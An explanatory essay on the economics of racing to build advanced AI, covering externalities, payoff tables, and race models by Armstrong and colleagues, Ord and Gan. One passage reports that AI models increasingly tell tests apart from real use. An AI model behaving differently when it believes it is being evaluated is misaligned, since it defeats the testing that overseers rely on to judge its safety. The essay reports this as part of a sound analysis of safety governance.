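# Institutions, incentives and the race to build transformative technology

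## What do institutions and incentives have to do with safety?

People who build a dangerous technology choose how fast to work and how much to spend on preventing harm. Engineering knowledge limits their choices, which also depend on rewards and penalties such as sales, lawsuits, inspections and the fear that a rival will finish first. Economists and lawyers have long studied these pressures in ordinary industries, and over the past decade or so a smaller group of researchers has applied the same methods to advanced AI.

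A developer is any company or state programme that builds the technology, and frontier developers are those that build the most capable AI models. Developers race when they go faster, or spend less on safety, than they would without rivals.

### The basic terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules with some means of applying them. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) included formal rules such as laws, informal rules such as norms and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. As an institution, a speed limit includes the number on the sign, drivers' shared sense of how far they can exceed it, and the police camera. Changing any of these changes how people drive. North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. He argued that which organisations form depends on the rules, so if the rules reward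 piracy, people will organise as pirates.

An incentive is anything that makes one choice better or worse than another for whoever is choosing. A deposit on a glass bottle is an incentive to return it, and so is a neighbour's disapproval of people who don't.

A transformative technology changes how large parts of an economy and a society work, as electricity did. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use the related term "general purpose technology" for one that radically affects many sectors of the economy, and they think AI could become one (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). This breadth matters for safety because the technology also affects people who never bought it.

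An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the person making the choice does not take into account. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, ranks externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who has good reason to pay for better ones, but also pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

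A public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the textbook example, since each household wants the lamp but would prefer that its neighbours pay for it. Nielsen (2024) argues in his essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the safety of a whole society is roughly a public good. If he is right, private markets will produce too little of it.

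An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. It can be stable even when it is bad for everyone in it. For example, when the front rows stand up at a concert, everyone behind them stands too. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, even though everyone would see just as well if they all sat.

A commitment problem arises when a promise would help both sides, but the person making it will later gain by breaking it, and the other side can foresee this. A builder who wants full payment before starting work has a commitment problem. In North's account, politicians have one too, because they trade promises for votes and voters have few ways to enforce the bargain. The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking the promise or makes it impossible to break. For example, customers hold back a third of the builder's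 fee until the roof is on.

### The safety that customers pay for, and the rest

Some safety needs no special institution beyond a working market. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer aircraft. In what he calls a safety loop, a product harms customers quickly and visibly, customers go elsewhere, and companies that want their business fix the fault. Makers of food and toys often anticipate this loop and fix faults before the first sale, usually with some pressure from regulators. Nielsen puts part of AI safety work in the same class, including the training on human ratings that makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive, which companies do partly because it helps sell their products.

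Market incentives lead a company to make its product safe only under certain conditions, which Askell and colleagues draw from the economics of product safety. The company must know how safe its product is. Buyers must also know, or find out soon, and they must prefer the safer product and act on that preference. The company must also expect to be around long enough for its reputation to matter. Advanced AI makes nearly all of these conditions harder to meet. For example, a hospital or a bank buying a large AI model can hardly inspect it any better than a passenger can inspect aviation software.

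Market pressure most obviously fails when a product harms third parties, since they aren't customers who can stop buying it. The market-failure passage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. The same passage also mentions harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which companies have less reason to invest in preventing. Its wording is cautious throughout (companies "may not" have sufficient incentives), which seems right because economists can explain why incentives should fall short far more easily than they can measure the shortfall.

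Refrigerators show that markets can fix some of a product's safety problems but not others. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, and market pressure led manufacturers to switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, a harm that buyers couldn't notice and that scientists took decades to understand. Governments eventually forced a worldwide change of refrigerant through the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Industry helped too. Nielsen points out that Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier, stood to profit from them, and came to support the switch. He wonders whether the treaties would have succeeded if Du Pont had opposed them.

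Rare catastrophes are a separate difficulty. Customers cannot learn from an accident that has never happened, and waiting for the first one is a poor plan if it is irreversible. The company also underweights the risk, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion sells a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year. The firm's own expected loss is at most $10 million, a hundredth as much, and a purely self-interested owner would spend on prevention accordingly. Askell and colleagues note that a disaster big enough to hit the company and its customers is not wholly external to it. Such an owner would still consider only their own share of the losses.

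A fair objection is that drug companies also gain a great deal from getting to market early, yet they do not generally compete by skimping on trials. Askell and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure have together made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the level below which competition cannot push safety. On that reading, drug companies are careful largely because of the institutions around them, and AI developers have fewer such institutions.

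### Two payoff tables

Competition adds another problem, which two tables show. Suppose developers A and B each choose between being careful and cutting safety. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers in the first table come from LibreTexts' *Some Classic Simultaneous Move Games*, with new labels.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
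|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A cuts safety** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by cutting safety and 4 by being careful. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by being careful. Cutting pays better whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains as an outcome in which nobody would have benefited by changing their own move alone. (The name comes from a story about prison sentences that the mathematician Albert Tucker devised to explain the game to psychologists.)

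A second version of the example changes only one payoff. The developer who cuts safety while the other is careful now gets 3 instead of 6, perhaps because customers shun the product or the lead is worth less than it looked.

**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cuts safety** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B is careful, A does better by being careful too (4 rather than 3), and if B cuts corners, A does better by cutting them too (2 rather than 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both cut corners. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they hunt alone.

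The good outcome depends on how likely A thinks B is to be careful. Call this probability *p*. Being careful gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and cutting corners gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. If the payoff for being the only careful one rose from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would drop to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners is better by 1 + *p*, so no value of *p* makes being careful the better choice, and A's temptation to cut corners grows as A becomes surer that B will be careful.

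This is why the two games need different solutions. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, good information and a believable promise can be enough, because neither side wants to cheat a partner it trusts. In the prisoner's dilemma, they achieve nothing unless the payoffs also change. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some solutions to the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

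Which table describes a real industry depends mostly on whether that top payoff is closer to 6 or to 3, and so on how much it is worth to arrive first. Askell and colleagues assume that the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, which makes a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game, though very rapid progress in AI would leave few rounds for punishment. The tables also simplify a great deal, because care comes in degrees, as formal race models allow, and a company may cut safety without realising it. Which table fits the United States and China is in dispute.

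### Who gains from what

"Developer A" is shorthand for many people whose interests only partly overlap. The company earns revenue. If it comes first, it may also gain a lasting lead, because its customers dislike switching and it has already secured scarce chips and researchers. Investors gain when the company grows in value, and they can lose only what they put in. An insurer earns the difference between premiums and claims, so it profits from judging danger accurately, unless the possible loss is too large for any insurer to pay. Customers want a useful, cheap product that does not hurt them.

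Governments have mixed motives. They are responsible for public safety, but Bengio and colleagues observe that they increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that other countries don't seem to be adopting. Voters put only weak pressure on them. One vote almost never decides an election, as North pointed out, so few people have a reason to study a technical question before voting.

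Staff are the hardest group to classify, because they work for pay and standing but many also care what their product does to the world. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, regard the purely profit-driven company as a worst case for analysis, and warn that treating companies that way can make them so. Nielsen is much more pessimistic. He thinks the fastest-growing companies will come to dominate, and that their safety teams will flourish where their work helps growth and wither where it hinders growth, whatever the people on those teams intend. The two accounts agree about safety work that increases sales but disagree about safety work that reduces them. Nielsen relies on an argument about selection and on conversations with people at the companies, which are suggestive at best. But his argument explains why leaders' good intentions might matter less than they appear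 to.

### Three ways to change a choice

The first is to change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 2 for cutting safety makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Fines, liability for damage and subsidies for safety work all change the payoffs. So does a Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the harm done to others. Nielsen considers such a tax on dangerous AI and finds it worth pursuing but very hard to set. Carbon is a far easier case because anyone can measure emissions, yet the official American estimate of the damage from a tonne of it went from about $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. An AI system may look harmless but contain a danger that nobody has found. A tax would also fall on people who use the system harmlessly.

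The second is to change what a developer can promise. Suppose A and B would both like to be careful, but neither believes the other. Each could place a deposit worth 3 with an outsider and forfeit it if they cut safety. The deposit works like the penalty, except that the developers impose it on themselves. Contracts, company charters and treaties can all serve this purpose if someone is able and willing to enforce them. Such a promise covers only safety, so A and B can still compete over everything else. Askell and colleagues are careful to make this distinction.

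The third is to change what others can observe. Nielsen borrows the urban writer Jane Jacobs's phrase "eyes on the street", which describes how passers-by make a neighbourhood safer, and he puts fire alarms and nuclear inspectors in the same category. Observation raises *p* when it shows each developer that the other is being careful, and in an assurance game that alone may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma it is still necessary, because nobody can fine a company or seize its deposit for a breach they can't detect. Observation also has drawbacks. It gives watchers power over those they watch, and companies have legitimate secrets, although Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy can also hide bad practice.

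This third method is the least developed for AI, and the other two depend on it. Developers know what went into a model and what went wrong during training, but outsiders mostly do not. Even with full access, outsiders would not know enough, because current tests are poor predictors of how a model will behave once people use it. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An inspector can fairly easily establish that a company ran its safety tests, but even the company may not know whether passing them means the model is safe.

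## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every developer knows the odds of disaster, regards it as the worst possible outcome for itself, and still takes large risks. A developer might therefore cut safety without underrating the danger or expecting most of the damage to fall on other people. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and several later models of AI races build on it.

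### The rules of the race

In the model, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which stands for talent, money and anything else that speeds up its work. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a developer's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

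The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Suppose one developer has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.9, for a score of 0.3. A rival with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5 scores 0.5 and wins, although it is less capable. The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 10% if the more careful developer had won.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer that loses to a rival whose AI is safe gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, the degree to which it minds the rival's success. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at *e* = 0.4 it thinks the rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. A company that expects the winner to take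 the whole market has high enmity even if it bears the winner no ill will. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster could also be an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, since that would leave every firm with nothing.

### How a small lead becomes a large risk

Suppose first that everyone knows every developer's capability. Then only the leader and the runner-up matter, and Δ (delta) is the gap in capability between them.

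The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s* and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − *e*. Overtaking therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/*e* without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. So the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, with a ceiling of 1, and this is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

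| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the runner-up has to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win, which makes winning worth just under 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen 0.6, overtaking would have been worth nearly 0.4 and staying behind only 0.3, so the runner-up would have overtaken. In the bottom row, staying behind is worth nothing, so the runner-up will accept any risk for a chance of winning. The leader then has to cut its safety until the runner-up would lose even with no precautions.

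Both developers do badly out of this. At *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both had to choose complete safety, the leader would still win because it is more capable, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But neither can achieve this alone. If only the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would get by losing. The more careful the leader is, the less safety the runner-up has to give up to overtake it.

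The formula gives the highest stable safety level, but lower levels can be stable too. A leader that expects the runner-up to cut its safety to 0.1 has to cut its own to 0.3 to stay ahead, and once both have done so, neither gains by changing its level alone.

### Why more information can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. This sounds odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In another, each developer knows only its own capability. In the last, everyone knows everything, as in the example above. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

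| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 developers, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 developers, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 developers, μ = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 developers, μ = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Cutting safety is an effective way to win when μ is low, but it gains a developer little when μ is high, because capability then mostly decides the race. The chance of disaster falls as μ rises in all three situations.

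Ignorance is the safest of the three cases in every row, and a short calculation shows why. When nobody knows who is ahead, every developer faces the same problem and chooses the same safety level, *s*. If one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes winning slightly more dangerous, and with *n* developers it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and the added danger balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The developer holds back because most small cuts would not change who wins, but all of them would make its own win more dangerous.

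With full information, the danger comes from close races, because a close runner-up knows exactly how much safety it must cut to win, and the leader knows how much it must cut to stay ahead. When each developer knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak developers, because those who know they are weak take the most risk. The most capable developer still wins, so a disaster is likely only if all of them are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. The third row of the table is an exception to the usual order. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, it is safer for developers to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

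This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, points out that under this rule a developer just behind its rival is certain to lose, so a tiny cut in safety can win it the entire prize. Uncertainty about capabilities makes the chance of winning change gradually instead, which is why ignorance helps in the model. One commenter argued that real races mostly lack such a sharp cutoff, since nobody can be sure who will win and the company that comes second can still earn a great deal. On that view, letting developers know a little more about each other probably does no harm.

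This objection seems right about ordinary product launches, where the second company to release a chatbot still finds customers. It is weaker if the first very capable system would quickly put its owner beyond competition, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. Another reader suggested that the pressure comes less from one final prize than from hundreds of small rounds, where the developer with the stronger product in each round earns the money to build the next one. A developer in that situation learns its position every few months, which makes the three information cases less distinct.

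### Why the number of developers matters

Going from two developers to five raises the danger in most cases in the table, for reasons that depend on what the developers know. If nobody knows any capabilities, each developer in a crowded race expects to lose, so it has less to fear from cutting safety and making its own unlikely win more dangerous. If every developer knows all the capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between first and second, which averages μ/(*n* + 1). With μ = 2, that gap is 0.67 for two developers and 0.33 for five, so the leader has about half as much room for safety.

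In the bottom rows, where each developer knows only its own capability, the effect can reverse. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, five developers are safer than two (0.5% against 2%), because the winner is weak only if every developer is weak, which is less likely with five than with two.

All of this assumes that newcomers are, on average, as capable as the developers already in the race, but real newcomers usually start well behind. In the full-information case, a developer in a distant fifth place changes nothing, because the leader responds only to the runner-up. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If several developers could each cause one, adding more would be dangerous even if nobody cut corners. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more developers make each one race harder, although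 he too holds fixed the danger that a given level of research effort creates across the industry.

### Would a developer rather let a safer rival win?

When safety is very low, winning is hardly better than disaster. A developer with a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding safely might well prefer to see a careful rival win. In his unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model to argue that companies are therefore unlikely to race all the way to the bottom on safety.

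The developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model have this preference whenever *e* is below 1. It is why the runner-up stays behind when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. Whether it makes very low safety unlikely depends on the race. With two developers, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 and full information, the leader's safety falls below 0.1 in only about 5% of races, which fits Ord's conclusion. With five developers, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, it falls below 0.1 in 67% of races, which does not fit.

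Ord's reasoning is weakest when the developers are evenly matched. Suppose Δ = 0 and *e* = 0.1, so that the developers are level and neither much minds losing. If both start with safety at 0.5, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.475. A developer that cuts its safety to 0.49 wins for certain, which is worth 0.49. Its rival then has the same reason to cut a little further, and so on down to zero. Each cut reduces safety so little that the fear of disaster never prevents it. Once both reach zero, a developer that restores its precautions loses to a rival that has none, so the rival's win is no longer safe, as Ord's argument requires it to be.

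However, safety falls to zero only if the odds of winning jump abruptly. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* instead assumes that the odds change smoothly. Under that assumption, cutting safety is worthwhile only if the proportional fall in the chance of a safe outcome, divided by the proportional rise in the chance of winning, is smaller than the proportion of value the developer would lose if its rival won instead. When the two developers are equally safe, that proportion of value is *e*.

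Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning, with safety of 0.8 and *e* = 0.5. If one cuts safety and raises its chance to 55%, that is a proportional increase of 10%. The cut is worth making if it lowers safety by 4%, to 0.768, but not if it lowers it by 6%, to 0.752. The same test explains why developers would stop cutting well before safety reaches zero. A cut of 0.01 removes 2% of the chance of a good outcome when safety is 0.5, but 20% when safety is 0.05. If small cuts improve the odds of winning only slightly, a developer whose safety is near zero does better by being more careful.

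The disagreement depends on how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. In a forum comment, Dafoe, who writes on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as this effect. There is no pressure when luck alone decides the outcome, or when one side is so far ahead that effort makes no difference, but it can be very strong when rivals are nearly level. Ord is right about races with plenty of luck or a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues' worst cases require a close race in which effort reliably decides who wins. Nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI, so neither model can settle the disagreement by itself.

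A developer may also cut safety without any enmity, because it thinks its rival is reckless. Suppose a careful developer cares only that whoever wins is safe. Its safety is 0.9 but it has only a 10% chance of winning, and its rival's safety is 0.3. Copying the rival completely would raise its chance to 50% and lower its safety to 0.3, with a steady trade-off in between. Its best choice is to go part of the way, to safety of about 0.68 and a 25% chance of winning, which raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 36% to 39%. The forum post considers this kind of case, and after a reader corrected the algebra, its author agreed that the developer should speed up if its initial chance of winning is below one in four. The post also covers the opposite case, in which a developer whose rival is much more careful should put more into safety and let its own chance of winning fall.

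Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this motive because all its developers face the same trade-off and know it. In practice the motive may be common, since any developer can easily believe it would be more careful than its rivals. If two developers each believe this, both will cut safety for what they consider a good reason.

### Dropping out, or not building at all

Ord also argues that developers could all do better by not racing, for example by choosing at random who drops out. Under the payoffs above, two level developers with *e* = 0.5 would cut safety to zero and each expect a payoff of 0. If they drew lots instead, and the winner built its AI alone with complete safety, one would get 1 and the other 0.5, so each would expect 0.75. Even at *e* = 1, each would expect 0.5. A lottery is most useful when the developers are level. If one is clearly ahead, the runner-up can stand aside,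 which leaves both better off whenever the lead is smaller than *e* and *e* is below 1.

It is hard to hold the loser to the deal. Once the winner of the draw has committed to complete safety, an evenly matched rival could cut its own safety slightly, finish first and get a payoff of nearly 1 instead of 0.5. Ord suggests that developers could at least enforce agreements on part of the problem, such as publishing safety research.

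Armstrong and colleagues also assume that somebody will build the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, allows both sides to refrain, with a payoff of 0. Winning with a safe AI has a payoff of *W*, a disaster has a payoff of −*D*, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*. Building while the rival refrains therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), so each side then prefers to refrain as long as the other does, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

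The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. It does not depend on how bad losing would be. One commenter on the post first thought that most people would fear disaster far more than they wanted to win, but withdrew the point because a leader who hopes advanced AI will save him from old age may want to win very badly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar pattern among firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, they prefer to stop only if their rivals also stop.

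Other recent models differ on how much fear of a shared disaster can restrain developers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit everyone doesn't affect when each side moves, because it cancels out of the comparison that determines the timing.

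### What institutions could change

An institution could change two parts of the formula for the leader's safety, enmity and the lead. Halving enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies and discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

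Sharing the gains reduces enmity even between developers that don't trust each other's values. Suppose *e* = 0.5 and the winner owes the loser a tenth of the prize. A safe win is now worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.6 to the loser. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6 before the runner-up wants to overtake. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.54 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.36, so both should want the arrangement in advance. Bova and colleagues find the same effect for a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. But the runner-up has to believe that the winner will pay, and it may doubt this because a company with the world's most powerful technology may be hard to sue.

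Widening the leader's margin is trickier. A merger between the top two developers usually helps, because it leaves the nearest rival further behind. But a merger between the second and third might create a company level with the leader, the most dangerous position in the model. Protecting whoever is ahead would also give every developer more reason to get ahead early. And if rivals fear what a dominant winner would do, enmity rises as the lead grows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies related reasoning to a leading and a lagging state.

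Governments and funders may also have some influence over μ, the relative importance of capability. Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about it, because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

In the model, disclosure raises the danger when it reveals capabilities. A close rival can't learn how much safety it must give up to win from a published method for preventing accidents, but it might from a report on how near the developer's next system is to completion. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a thorough account of what makes a system dangerous also describes what it can do. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and developers that know nothing about each other will find it hard to reach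 any agreement. An outside assessor could see the details and tell rivals only whether a developer had met an agreed standard. That would reassure rivals about the developer's care without revealing the size of the lead.

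## What makes a race faster or more dangerous?

A developer may go too fast because it wants the prize, the gain from arriving first rather than later. It may also go too fast because it counts only part of the danger it adds to the shared hazard, the chance that any developer causes a catastrophe that harms all of them and the public. The two causes call for different remedies. Sharing the winnings reduces the prize, but a developer will still ignore most of the harm its speed does to others. Gan's November 2026 model separates the two causes and quantifies each.

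### The parts of the model

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers go through this period at the same time. Each has its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which doubles every six months. A developer uses 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how much to use for making its models more capable. The rest goes to serving customers.

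Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But progress speeds up as models improve and help with the research. A developer that spends half its compute on capability research finishes in 18 months, reaching the halfway point after about 15.

Safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. The danger in any month is

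(danger of running the current system + danger of each step forward × speed of progress) × *e*^(−safety knowledge).

A slower developer reaches each dangerous stage knowing more but spends longer there. Delay is worthwhile only if the learning outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research taught developers nothing, slowing down would raise the danger, and even a rule binding every developer at once would not slow them.

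A developer's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

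Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risks are small. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability.)

Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a developer simply because it gets its money sooner. It is worth another 2.5% because the developer is more likely to win the prize, so the total gain is 2.75%. But a developer counts only a third of the danger that it adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals. A month's delay therefore has to remove three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the developer will accept it. With *N* developers, the general formula for this hurdle is

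*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* (kappa) measures how much a lead improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake.

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together. Nobody's odds change and the rule takes the whole danger into account, so the hurdle is only 0.25%. These are the results, including two cases in which only one cause of excess speed remains:

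| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 0.06% share is still more compute than the developer had in total at the start, because compute has grown nearly 3,000-fold after 69 months of doubling. The result depends on compute growing without interruption for almost six years, and on governments and companies keeping to the rule throughout. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, its best outcome would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

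### Which cause matters more

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and making developers count all the danger then cuts it to 6%, so removing the contest accounts for 91% of the improvement. In the opposite order, making developers count all the danger cuts the chance from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then cuts it to 6%, which is only 39% of the improvement.

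The answer changes because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples a developer's gain from speed, but that gain is only 0.25% before tripling if there is no contest. The contest adds 7.5% with the tripling and 2.5% without it. There is no single correct order, and Gan also reports the average, 65%.

The split also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate should therefore give more weight to the harm that developers ignore.

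### What the numbers rest on

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of real companies or risks. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes from that example a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, which he uses to set how fast safety knowledge builds up. He chose the size of the prize himself.

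He also didn't measure the strength of the contest. He assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. His finding that the contest is powerful therefore partly restates that assumption. But the calculation also shows that impatience and the ignored danger together come to only 0.75% a month, far too little to explain such a fast race when a month's delay would remove 8.3%.

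The calibration fails in some plausible cases. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, developers don't settle on half their compute, however strong the contest is. Each month is so dangerous that they have another reason to hurry through takeoff, and a developer whose rivals choose 50% does better by either almost stopping or going at full speed. If the contest keeps its original strength, they all go at full speed.

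It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. At 10%, a month's delay removes only 0.63%, so developers would spend more than half their compute on capability research even with no prize to win. This is a serious problem because the median risk estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so his figure for the risk at full speed should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

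### Partial remedies

Making every developer spend more on safety helps less if they keep racing. When the share of compute spent on safety rises from 5% to 25%, racing developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a shared rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%. The shift into capability research is probably larger in the model than it would be in reality, because the model's developers earn nothing from customers during takeoff and so lose nothing by no longer serving them.

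If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. For this reason, Gan expects that agreements that audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

One careful developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If only one developer adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve, and most of it comes from the careful developer's own work becoming safer. If the rivals had not reacted, the chance would be about 61% under the model's formula.

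When one developer slows down slightly in a nearly level race, its rivals may not respond. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. Below that threshold, they speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is exactly the ratio in the main case, so rivals there do not respond. With four it is 8. An example of caution is therefore less likely to spread in a crowded race unless the prize is very large.

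Open publication does better than either, at least in its ideal form, where every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward, which changes the common arrival date and the common danger in the same proportion. The developer therefore faces the same trade-off between them as someone setting a common rule, and the industry slows to the coordinated pace without any limit on speed.

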